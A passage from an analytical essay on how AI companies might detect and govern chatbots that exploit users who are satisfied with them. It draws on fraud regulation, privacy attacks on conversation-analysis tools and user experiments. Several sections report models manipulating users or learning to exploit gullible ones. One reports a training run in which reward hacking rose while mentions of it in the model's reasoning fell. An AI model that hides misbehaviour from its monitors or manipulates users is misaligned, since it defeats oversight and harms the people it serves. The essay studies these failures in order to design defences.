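The FCA looked only at frauds that had succeeded, so its review can't show how many frauds these checks stopped or how many customers had to explain a legitimate payment.

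An AI company has almost the opposite problem from a bank. It can read the whole conversation that won the user's trust, but it rarely sees what happens to the user's money, sleep or friendships.

### Searching the conversations that users liked

A company could start by examining conversations that users rated highly but that an independent judge considers harmful, since it is least likely to learn about these from complaints. Sharma and colleagues came close to this when they classified rated Claude conversations by their disempowerment potential. A company could go further by tracking, for each new model, the share of thumbs-up conversations that the judge flags. If that share rises along with the ratings, the company should be suspicious of the higher ratings.

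The judge could be a person or a language model that hasn't been trained to predict users' approval. Either would still miss a lot, because most conversations get no rating and a transcript may not show what the user did next.

Reading conversations on this scale also threatens users' privacy. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without staff reading them. One language model summarises what each user asked for and leaves out identifying details. The tool then groups similar conversations and drops groups that are too small. Another model describes each remaining group, and the tool checks these descriptions for private information.

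These protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the tool that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and were almost never wrong when they thought they had succeeded. Their success rate fell when the tool analysed more conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also reported that outside testers had failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit did not consider an attacker like theirs. They want formal guarantees, meaning mathematical limits on what anyone can learn about one person.

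Stronger privacy protection can also hide the harm that oversight is meant to find. Suppose the tool drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 shows a particular kind of exploitation. A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten of these, so the tool would either drop them or put them in a larger group with a harmless label such as "relationship advice". The sample would need at least 50,000 conversations for them to form their own group.

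### Why most alarms would be false

Nobody knows what share of chatbot users are victims of exploitation. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and that a detector catches 90% of victims and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 8% of the users it flags would be victims, because 1% of everyone else is far more people than all the victims.

A second, independent sign helps a lot. Suppose 50% of exploited users and 2% of other users show it. The table shows the results for 100,000 users.

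| Users | Exploited | Not exploited | Chance that a user in this row is exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Flagged by the detector and showing the second sign | 45 | 20 | 69% |

The same result follows from multiplying the odds by the ratio of hits to false alarms for each sign:

(1 ÷ 999) × (90 ÷ 1) × (50 ÷ 2) = 2.25, or 69%

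Requiring both signs improves accuracy, but the company now finds only 45 of the 100 victims. Almost a third of the users with both signs are still false alarms, and a person reviewing their cases would read private conversations that show nothing wrong.

The calculation works only if the two signs produce different false alarms. If both come from language models reading the same transcript, both models may mistake a novelist's dialogue for a real manipulative relationship. If the second sign appears in half of the first detector's false alarms, it is as common among them as among the victims, so it adds no information and the chance stays at 8%. Combining a reading of the conversation with a report from a worried relative is therefore better than combining two readings of the same conversation.

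A detector that is poor at identifying exploited users may still be good at comparing versions of a chatbot, which doesn't require identifying anyone. If a new version doubles the number of exploited users to two in 1,000, the first detector flags 1.18% of users instead of 1.09%. With a million users on each version, that is about 890 more flags, far more than chance would produce. However, flags would rise by about as much if the new version exploited nobody extra but raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps by writing more affectionately. Somebody would have to check a random sample of the flagged conversations to tell which had happened.

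### Breaking results down by vulnerability

Averages over all users can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a new version raises the share of harmful conversations among them from 5% to 15%, while the share among everyone else stays at 1%. The overall share rises only from 1.08% to 1.28%. The company would have to look at the vulnerable group separately to see that harm had tripled. It would have to measure that group's harm as well as its approval, because rising approval alone would look like good service.

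A judge may also need to know who the user is to recognise the harm. A plan for eating less may be sensible for most people and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared the safety scores that an evaluator gave with and without detailed information about the user. The evaluator missed risks when it lacked this information, especially for highly vulnerable users. Adding details that users might realistically mention in their questions helped only slightly. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for each level of vulnerability.

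This method misses people nobody has identified as vulnerable. Many firms in the FCA's review learned that a customer was vulnerable only after the fraud, and the victims the FBI telephoned were mostly tech-savvy people between 30 and 60.

It also requires the company to know who is lonely, ill or recently bereaved. Such a list would be valuable to a thief. It would also be dangerous if it reached the chatbot, because Williams and colleagues' models learned to exploit users whom their notes described as gullible. Users could volunteer the information, as one bank allows in its app, and the company could keep it away from the chatbot and its training data. The company would then not have to infer anyone's mental health from private messages, though the volunteers would not be typical.

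### Asking what users did and gave up

A company could ask users whether they have cancelled plans in order to keep chatting, borrowed money to pay for it, or stopped confiding in someone, instead of asking whether they are satisfied. Surveys of fraud victims suggest that people more readily report a loss than say they were deceived.

An experiment with chatbots supports the same conclusion. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In 10 of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate participants, for example by flattering them or favouring one product. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. Even those who had read a briefing on the tactics flagged only about 10% of the manipulative messages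 on average.

Participants' choices were more revealing than their flags. In the group that got no help, participants followed 72% of the chatbot's slanted recommendations, and half chose a hotel that had lower ratings and cost more than the alternative. Some might have preferred that hotel anyway, and the experiment had no unbiased chatbot for comparison. Still, the hotel bookings would have given a company a reason to investigate, even though it would have found almost nothing by counting flags.

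People can also lie about what they did, just as many of the fraud victims lied to their banks. The questions are intrusive, but users can see what the company asks and refuse to answer. Those with the most to hide will probably refuse most often.

### Following people over time

Much of the harm may be visible only across many conversations. Sixty chats in a row at two in the morning may mean that someone has stopped sleeping properly, which a single chat would not show. A company that judges one conversation at a time could miss this, much as the bank missed the 403 payments.

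The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues each followed chatbot users for about four weeks. The Claude study analyzed each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person from one conversation to the next.

To follow a user, a company has to link her conversations, which creates a record much more revealing than any single conversation. It could reduce the privacy risk by keeping only counts, such as the number of nights she chatted past midnight, and deleting them after a few months. It would still miss conversations on a second account or with a rival chatbot. Banks have the same problem when a fraudster tells a victim to open an account elsewhere.

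Outcomes such as savings, sleep and time spent with friends are the most direct measures of harm. A bank already has some of this information, but a chatbot company would need volunteers to keep diaries or share data from their phones. This information may be more private than anything they tell the chatbot. Outcome measures also can't show what caused a change. For example, someone may sleep badly because of a divorce and talk to a chatbot because she can't sleep.

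### Trials that pause or change the chatbot

Random assignment can separate these explanations. A company could ask some volunteers to stop using its chatbot for a month, or give them a version that is just as warm but more honest, and then compare their sleep, spending and contact with friends to everyone else's. Kirk and colleagues ran a trial of this kind, randomly giving people friendlier or colder versions of one model. OpenAI's brief withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was an unplanned pause, but it had no control group and lasted about a day.

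Rare harm is very hard to find this way. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about

16 ÷ *d*²

people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of *d* standard deviations. If exploitation makes one user in 1,000 worse off by a full standard deviation and affects nobody else, *d* is 0.001 and each group needs 16 million people. Kirk and colleagues' main trial had 2,028 participants, so at that rate it would have included about two exploited users. Its finding that friendly models had no average effect on emotional health therefore says very little about rare victims.

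A trial needs fewer people if detectors select likely victims first. If the trial includes only users flagged by the first detector in the table, about 8% of them are victims, and each group needs roughly 2,300 people. If it includes only those who also show the second sign, 35 people in each group could be enough. These figures assume an effect of a full standard deviation. The real effect would probably be smaller, but the second trial would still need far fewer people than the first.

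A trial needs little private information beyond the outcomes, but if the company invited only flagged users, they would learn that it had been monitoring them for signs of trouble. People who can't bear to go a month without the chatbot would probably decline a pause, so the trial would miss some of the most attached users. They might be more willing to try a different version of the chatbot.

### Reports from relatives

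Relatives can see changes that neither the user nor the company reports. Most of the romance-scam victims Whitty interviewed said a friend or relative had warned them during the scam. Family members also report frauds to banks, but some firms in the FCA's review were reluctant to act because the relatives had no authority over the account. One victim's father told a local branch about the fraud and the victim's vulnerabilities. The branch did nothing, and the fraud continued for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000.

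An AI company could accept such reports and count how many concern each version of its chatbot. The company can listen to a relative without revealing what the user has said, or even whether she has an account. But the relative would be sharing the user's private information without her consent, and some reports would come from controlling partners or from parents who dislike the idea of an AI friend.

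Relatives' reports also miss people who have no close relatives or have hidden their conversations from them. These may be the people for whom a chatbot matters most. The reports are useful because relatives make different mistakes from a transcript classifier. A mother who has never read her son's chats may misjudge why he has stopped coming to dinner, but her mistake won't come from misreading the chats.

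### Testing chatbots with simulated vulnerable users

Developers can test a chatbot before release by having another language model play a vulnerable user. This doesn't intrude on real users' privacy unless the developers base the characters on actual conversations. It can also expose harm that ordinary tests miss. Williams and colleagues' harmful models, for example, passed standard tests that included no gameable users.

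*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users who had various mental-health problems. Risky behaviour was common and typically built up over several turns. The chatbots differed in their average risk and in which users brought it out, so a chatbot that did well overall could still do badly with one kind of user. The researchers also warn that making a chatbot more empathetic might stop it from encouraging obvious harm but make users more dependent on it.

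Two more recent tests also use long conversations. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated user in crisis talks to a companion app for 20 turns. Another model judges how much danger the user is in after each message, whether the chatbot has noticed, and whether its reply is protective or harmful. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulated user the same objectives for every chatbot but lets it adapt to the chatbot's replies. The developers chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play the user after five of their own experts rated six models for realism without knowing which was which.

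Even in a realistic conversation, a simulated user can't lose sleep or stop seeing her sister, and 20 turns would not reproduce a friendship that lasted for years. A model may also pass the test if the simulated users don't resemble the people it has learned to exploit.

The designers also have to decide what counts as harm. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, scored 25 models on six behaviours that they think support people's control over their own lives, such as correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. A model loses points if it agrees to be a user's companion, although the researchers accept that some people would consider this appropriate. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting users' unusual values, such as caring more about palindromes than money. The researchers therefore advise against ranking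 models by their overall score or training them to maximise it.

### Warning users while they talk

Some newer tools warn users of suspected manipulation and let them judge whether the warning makes sense. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) studied 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking risks with their savings. About half saw labels that named the chatbot's tactics and explained its hidden aim. They moved an average of 3.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without the labels. They also considered the chatbot's advice more biased and its intentions worse, so much of the other group's approval depended on not knowing what the chatbot was doing.

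The labels were accurate because the researchers had the manipulative chatbot plan its tactics before each reply, and took the labels from the plan. An outside overseer would not have that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. The model scored between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The chatbot was deliberately subtle, as we should expect of one that has learned to keep users happy while exploiting them.

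*AI Watchdog* used a classifier that read only the conversation. When it detected possible manipulation, an animated dog barked and the user saw a warning suggesting that they think again. Among the 30 people who could dismiss these warnings, compliance with slanted recommendations was 54%, compared with 72% in the group without help. In the warned group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the other group. Making people write a response before they could continue did not clearly help. The warnings changed what people did, but did not make them more likely to flag manipulation or to say afterwards that it had been present.

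In that group, the classifier caught about 8.7 of the ten scripted manipulations and raised about 4.1 alarms on the other 18 replies, so roughly two thirds of its alarms were right. But the script made more than a third of the replies manipulative. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative and the classifier made mistakes at the same rates, about 4% of its alarms would be right. A user would soon learn to ignore the dog or start to distrust an honest chatbot. Neither experiment tested how people respond to warnings about a chatbot that is treating them fairly.

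The monitor also raises a privacy problem because it reads every message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a classifier that anybody can download, so that a later version could run on the user's device and send nothing to another company. Their prototype did not do this. A monitor on the user's device would protect her privacy well, but overseers would learn nothing from it unless she agreed to share at least a count of its alarms.

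### What happens when a model trains against the detector

A company with a working detector will be tempted to train its chatbot to avoid setting it off. This training rewards the chatbot equally for no longer exploiting people and for exploiting them in ways the detector misses.

A training run at Google shows how putting pressure on a model's written reasoning can make misbehavior harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by a method the developers didn't intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small run, separate from any released model, in which training put direct pressure on this reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the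 reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model hacked 100 times at the start, its reasoning mentioned about 89 of those hacks. If hacking then rose by 26%, to 126 hacks, the reasoning mentioned only about 80. An overseer who counted these mentions would have concluded that hacking had fallen by 10%, when it had risen. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's reasoning mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

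This was one small run that did not involve exploiting users, but a detector for exploitation could fail in the same way. Suppose that training against the first detector in the table stops half of the exploitation and changes the rest into forms that the detector catches only 10% of the time. Of the 100 exploited users in every 100,000, 50 would remain, and the detector would flag five of them. The number of real victims it finds would fall by 94%, although exploitation would fall by only half. Only about one in 200 of its alarms would be correct.

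A company can keep some of its detectors out of training and use them only to check the trained model. If the detector used in training shows a large improvement and the held-out one does not, the model has probably learned to evade the first. The held-out detector also becomes less reliable if the company repeatedly picks the model version that scores best on it, so outsiders could hold some tests that the company never sees.

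Some signs are also harder for a chatbot to manipulate than others. It completely controls its written reasoning and its side of the transcript. It has some influence over questionnaire answers, since it could persuade a lonely user that she is less lonely than before. It has much less control over how long she sleeps or what is in her bank account. Reports from relatives fall in between. Fraudsters coached their victims on what to tell the bank, and a chatbot that lost reward whenever a user's family complained could learn to suggest that the user keep the conversations private.

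## When may an overseer act against a satisfied user's wishes?

An overseer needs little evidence to stop training a model on a satisfied user's approval, because she loses almost nothing. Restricting what she does with her own money or time requires strong evidence about her in particular. The evidence needed to change how the model behaves falls somewhere in between, depending on how much worse the change would make things for everyone else. The hardest cases are fraud victims who insist on paying after a warning, and British and Singaporean law handle them very differently.

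### The case for leaving satisfied users alone

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against interfering in people's private lives. He reasoned that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so when society interferes, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. He also thought that a person's own way of living is valuable because it is their own, even if another might have suited them better.

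Anyone who judges users by their transcripts has the disadvantage Mill described of knowing less about people's circumstances than they do themselves. A woman who chats at three every morning may seem to have stopped sleeping, but she may be a nurse on her break. If she says the conversations help her, she is drawing on everything that happened to her that week, while the overseer has seen only the transcript.

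Experts have also been badly wrong about people who said they were content. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder from 1952 to 1973, so when a gay man said he was happy, a psychiatrist could conclude that he didn't understand his own condition. In a 1957 study, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay and 30 straight men. Experts who saw the results without being told whose they were could not tell the two groups apart.

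A theory that counts satisfaction as a symptom is impossible to refute. If users complain, they are being harmed, and if they are happy, the harm must run deep. Such a theory also contradicts itself. Suppose that 10% of users are exploited and 80% are satisfied. The 10% must be the weighted average of the rates among satisfied and dissatisfied users. If satisfied users have a 12% chance of being exploited, the chance for dissatisfied users must be

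(10% − 0.8 × 12%) ÷ 0.2 = 2%

The fraud evidence supports the claim that satisfaction often doesn't rule out exploitation, which researchers can test by checking bank balances, for example. It doesn't support the stronger claim that praise is a warning sign, which would also mean treating complaints as reassuring.

Some AI developers defend deference too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company's internal phrase for its policy was "Treat our adult users like adults". Under this policy, an adult who asks ChatGPT for flirtatious conversation should get it. A month earlier, Altman had written that he would be proud of ChatGPT even if people relied on it a lot, provided they were moving towards their own goals and became more satisfied with life over the years. He thought it would be bad if they felt better after each chat while ChatGPT nudged them away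 from their long-term well-being, "however they define it". This standard still lets users decide what counts as well-being. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also leans towards autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it. Both companies earn money from the users whose freedom they defend, which is a good reason to check their evidence but doesn't refute Mill's argument.

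Mill allows some interference. If an officer sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him, the officer may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Someone who approves because they have been deceived is like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. But Mill doesn't discuss a man who hears the warning, decides that the officer is lying and walks on.

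### Whose choice is a payment made after a warning?

Many fraud victims do that. Sorell and Whitty (2019) ask in *Online Romance Scams And Victimhood* whether these victims share responsibility for their losses. Tom Sorell is a philosopher, and Monica Whitty is the psychologist who interviewed the romance-scam victims described earlier.

Sorell and Whitty argue that responsibility comes in degrees. People are less responsible if they made an understandable mistake, acted under a compulsion or were coerced. A first-time victim often has a good excuse, since scammers have spent years refining their stories. She has less of an excuse if the police have told her that the man she is paying is a fraud. If she then keeps paying more or less willingly, they think she has enough control to share responsibility with the scammer.

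Once a victim is attached to the scammer, she may be unable to weigh the evidence well enough to save herself, even if she knows about the scam. A loving partner gives the other person the benefit of the doubt and helps in an emergency without demanding proof. In this respect the victim "often acts as a lover morally should", and her mistake is in the false beliefs her love is based on.

On this account, the payment is usually her own choice, at least in part. But that doesn't mean she deserves the loss, which can be far out of proportion to her carelessness. Some victims who had little to begin with end up destitute.

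Sorell and Whitty want help for a fraud victim to begin with advice, because blocking her phone, email or payments seems to deny that she can make choices. They would allow blocking once conscientious advice has failed and her losses have become unaffordable. A widow with £2 million could therefore go on sending £50 a month to a man she has been told is a criminal, but a bank could stop someone about to send him as much as her only home is worth.

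The condition about unaffordable losses is difficult to apply to chatbots because nobody can say how many evenings with a chatbot are too many. A bank, by contrast, can estimate how much money a customer can afford to lose.

### A bank's duty to obey

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (Lord Leggatt, 2023), Britain's Supreme Court had to decide whether a bank should have refused to carry out the instructions of a customer who was being defrauded. A man who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they needed to move their savings to "safe accounts", and persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. On 5 March 2018 a detective visited the couple and warned them that she believed someone was defrauding them. Over the next eight days, Mrs Philipp went to her bank branch twice and sent a total of £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates.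 Barclays telephoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

The detective visited again, and the police then alerted Barclays, which froze the account. The couple tried to send another £250,000 and invented an urgent contract to get the block lifted. They accepted that it was a fraud only after the detective's third visit.

Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have made the payments she had requested if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The court unanimously rejected this. Leggatt wrote that a bank must carry out its customer's instructions promptly and that judging whether they are wise is not its job. Her lawyers argued that she had never really intended to pay criminals. Leggatt replied that an intention based on a lie is still real, so Mrs Philipp had not made the payments unintentionally. The lie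 gave her a claim against the fraudster but not against the bank, which had followed her instructions.

If a chatbot wins a user's trust by telling her something false, the company that built it is morally closer to the fraudster than to Barclays, even if she asked for what she got, as the bank's customer did. Barclays had not deceived anyone, and Leggatt explains that a person who agrees to a transaction because of fraud can usually set it aside against the fraudster, but not against innocent parties.

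An AI company also often knows things that its users don't. Leggatt considered it important that, before the police alerted Barclays, the bank knew nothing important about the payments that Mrs Philipp didn't. She knew how large they were, where they were going and that she had never dealt with the recipients. He thought that once a bank learns from the police that a payment may be the result of fraud, it might be right to hold the payment, tell the customer and ask whether she still wants to make it, but he didn't decide whether the law requires this. An AI company may know from its own tests that its model praises nearly every business plan, which a user reading that praise can't know. By the same reasoning, the company should at least tell her and let her decide what to do with the praise.

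Under the ruling, a bank may still have to make inquiries before it pays if it has reason to believe that a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her money. Barclays's terms also allowed it to refuse payments that it reasonably thought were connected to fraud, so it was entitled to block the £250,000, but Leggatt stressed that this right did not oblige it to do so.

He left it to Parliament to decide who should bear such losses. A 2023 law required the payments regulator to make banks reimburse some fraud victims, and the FCA's *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* says people may now get back up to £85,000. The law covers only payments through Britain's Faster Payments system, so it wouldn't have helped the Philipps, who sent their money abroad. Consumer campaigners had argued that making banks liable would give them a reason to prevent fraud. A similar rule would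 put pressure on AI companies without taking any choices away from users.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore decided that refunds and warnings were not enough. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, a speech introducing the bill, minister of state Sun (2025) said that victims had sent the money themselves in 86% of the scams reported in the first nine months of 2024. One 33-year-old man had met a woman online who led him into a fake investment. He sent S$200,000, refused to believe warnings from his banks and the police, and then tried to borrow from his parents to invest more. Neither the banks nor the police had the legal power to stop him.

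The police have had that power since 1 July 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), an officer can issue a restriction order if the officer reasonably believes two things:

- the person will send money to a scammer, withdraw money to give to one, or borrow for a scammer's benefit
- the order is necessary to protect that person

The order stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals, card payments and loans, normally at Singapore's seven main retail banks. The police are supposed to use it only after other attempts to convince the victim have failed. Sun said, for example, that the police might not issue an order if the victim agreed to let a trusted sibling monitor payments through a joint account.

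An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, by up to 30 days each time. It must lapse after 180 days, even if the victim still intends to pay. Sun told Parliament that "the responsibility must lie with the individual" if they insist on paying after that.

The person can ask the police for money for daily expenses and, with bills or other proof, for larger amounts. She can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal. The appeal is the weakest of the safeguards, because the police also impose and extend the order. Orders cover joint accounts too, so they may freeze an innocent husband's money. They also stop automatic bill payments, because banks said they could not exempt these without major changes to their systems.

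Hazel Poa, a member of Parliament, suggested letting people opt out of the orders, since they have the right to decide how to use their own money. Sun replied that the orders were temporary and a last resort. A more direct answer is that scammers would tell their victims to opt out. But that objection wouldn't apply to someone who opted out years before she met any scammer. If she knew how these frauds work and still preferred to take the risk, her decision would be hard to dismiss.

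Even some opponents of paternalism could accept a restriction order because it is temporary. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) allows temporary interference to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary. A restriction order gives the police time to present the facts, then returns the decision to the victim. But six months is a long time for finding out, and the order is meant to change her mind, which goes further than Feinberg's argument.

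To issue an order, the police also need reason to believe that the recipient is a scammer; an unwise payment is not enough. Sun said that they would need "clear and incontrovertible evidence" of an offence if the suspect was a friend or lover whom the person knew in real life. A Singaporean therefore remains free to spend her savings on an unsuitable boyfriend who is not scamming her. The Act would not help someone who was merely too attached to a chatbot, because selling an honest companion app is not a scam.

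The police have used the power less than the government expected. Sun had predicted five to ten orders a month, but there were 12 by 15 February 2026, or fewer than two a month. In *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, the home affairs minister, Shanmugam (2026), told Parliament that the police had lifted one order early because the person was no longer at risk. Two had lasted the maximum period and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests.

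The low number suggests that the police do treat the orders as a last resort, although they may also be missing victims who need one. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026. In 80.8% of them, or about 13,600 cases, victims sent the money themselves. But most people who report a scam have already realised they were scammed, so an order would be pointless for them.

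Three finished orders are too few to show whether the policy works, and the figures don't record whether the two people whose orders ran out started paying again. If they did, the orders mainly delayed their losses. The woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk was still talking to the impostor in March 2026, when any order from July 2025 would have expired. Restricting her accounts had protected her remaining money but hadn't changed her mind.

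Singapore's Parliament unanimously passed further scam legislation on 9 September 2026 (AsiaOne, *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities*, 2026). The *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) barely changes restriction orders, though it requires banks to give the police the details of people who must be told about an order. During the debate, Goh said the government saw no need for now to replace a full block with graduated limits (*Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, 2026).

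The main new powers target accounts and people that help scammers. The police can have an account disabled for 30 days, and extend this once, if they suspect someone will use it for a scam. They can also restrict a suspected helper's access to services such as banking for up to three years. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of Parliament worried about innocent people losing their accounts.

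Singapore therefore requires less proof, and allows longer restrictions, to protect people from others than to protect them from their own decisions. Mill would have approved of this difference, though perhaps not of every power. In practice the two cases overlap, because scammers also manipulate some of the people who lend them accounts, and a victim's family may depend on the money she sends to the scammer.

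### Dropping a rating, changing a model, restricting a person

An AI company that doubts a user's approval can exclude that approval from training, change how its model behaves, or restrict the user. The case against paternalism applies much more strongly to some of these actions than to others.

Leaving a rating out of training hardly affects the person who gave it. She keeps the same chatbot, and nobody tells her she is wrong about it. A thumbs-up is not an instruction like Mrs Philipp's payment order, so ignoring it doesn't override a decision about her own life. Training on the rating also affects the answers strangers get, so the decision to train on it falls outside the private sphere that Mill wanted to protect.

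A simple calculation shows how much the necessary evidence varies. Let *p* be the chance that a user is exploited, *H* the harm that acting would prevent if she is, and *C* the cost of acting if she isn't. Acting does more good than harm if

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Losing one sound rating among millions does very little harm. Suppose training on a misleading rating does 20 times as much harm as losing a sound one. The company should then drop a rating if the chance of exploitation is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The hypothetical detector in the previous section would meet this threshold, even though only 8% of the users it flagged were exploited.

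Restricting an adult who is not being exploited is a serious wrong. If that wrong is as bad as the harm that a restriction would prevent for an exploited user, the threshold is 50%. If restrictions also work only one time in three, the threshold rises to 75%. Even the users who showed both warning signs in that example would not reach it, because only 69% of them were exploited. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the thresholds would remain under most reasonable assumptions.

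However, if a company ignored all approval from lonely or grieving users, the people who most need good answers would have no say in what the next model learns. They would include some of the Reddit users who were grateful for ChatGPT's reassurance. The company should therefore look for better evidence about such conversations, for example by asking the users again weeks later, instead of just deleting their ratings.

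Changing the model affects everyone, including users who know its faults and like it as it is. But much of what a company might change isn't paternalistic, because it restrains the company rather than its users. A company that stops its chatbot from lying about failed bookings takes no freedom away from users, just as a man who decides to sell water to a hiker in the desert at a fair price takes none away from the hiker.

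The objection is stronger when a company removes something users knowingly enjoy, such as a warm tone. The loss to satisfied users then matters a great deal. Suppose a model exploits one user in 1,000 and each of them loses the equivalent of $1,000. A change that stopped all the exploitation would be worthwhile only if everybody else lost the equivalent of less than about $1 each. Removing false claims would easily meet that condition. Making the model colder for everyone might not, since Kirk and colleagues found that people considered friendly models more engaging and that the friendliness had no average effect on emotional health.

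The company can make this kind of decision by comparing versions, without identifying any exploited user. It could also make the more honest version the default, explain the difference, and let users choose a more flattering one. Some attached users would choose flattery for bad reasons, but their choice would no longer depend on deception.

An AI company could restrict a user by limiting her hours, closing her account or contacting her family. Singapore's police can investigate who is receiving the money before they act, but an AI company usually knows only what the user does on its service. It would need strong evidence about her, and should warn her first, set a time limit on the restriction and allow an appeal to somebody independent. Even then, she could open another chatbot within a minute, perhaps a worse one, or lose the only support she has. An immediate threat to life is different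 because there may be no time to persuade her, as in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge.

### What the rules require of chatbots

The European Union's AI Act has banned two practices close to exploitation since 2 February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For the first ban to apply, the system must also impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

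Neither ban makes an exception for satisfied users. Both apply if a system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that wasn't its objective, so they can cover a model that has learned to exploit people without anybody planning it. But the harm must be significant, and a chatbot that leaves people slightly less willing to apologise after a quarrel probably doesn't meet that standard. The Act also doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability. It does list a person's social or economic situation, but its examples are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

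California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft also targeted the unpredictable rewards that some products use to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part.

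For adults, the law therefore mainly prevents one kind of deceived approval, that of people who don't know they are talking to a machine. It does little about attached approval. For example, it doesn't require a break reminder for a woman who knows her companion is software but can't bring herself to say goodnight to it.

The companies' own standards go further on dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on it to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section tells them to respect users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI also announced that it would test new models for emotional reliance before release. It estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, then about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Anthropic's constitution asks whether users would,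 on reflection, endorse their reliance. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because they make our lives better, not because we feel compelled to.

These standards would count against a model that made people dependent, even if those people rated it highly. But the companies wrote the standards, can change them, and mostly judge their own compliance. The EU and California rules are binding but don't cover most emotional dependence among adults. All four deal with how a chatbot behaves, and none prevents a company from training on the approval of users it has reason to think are being exploited.
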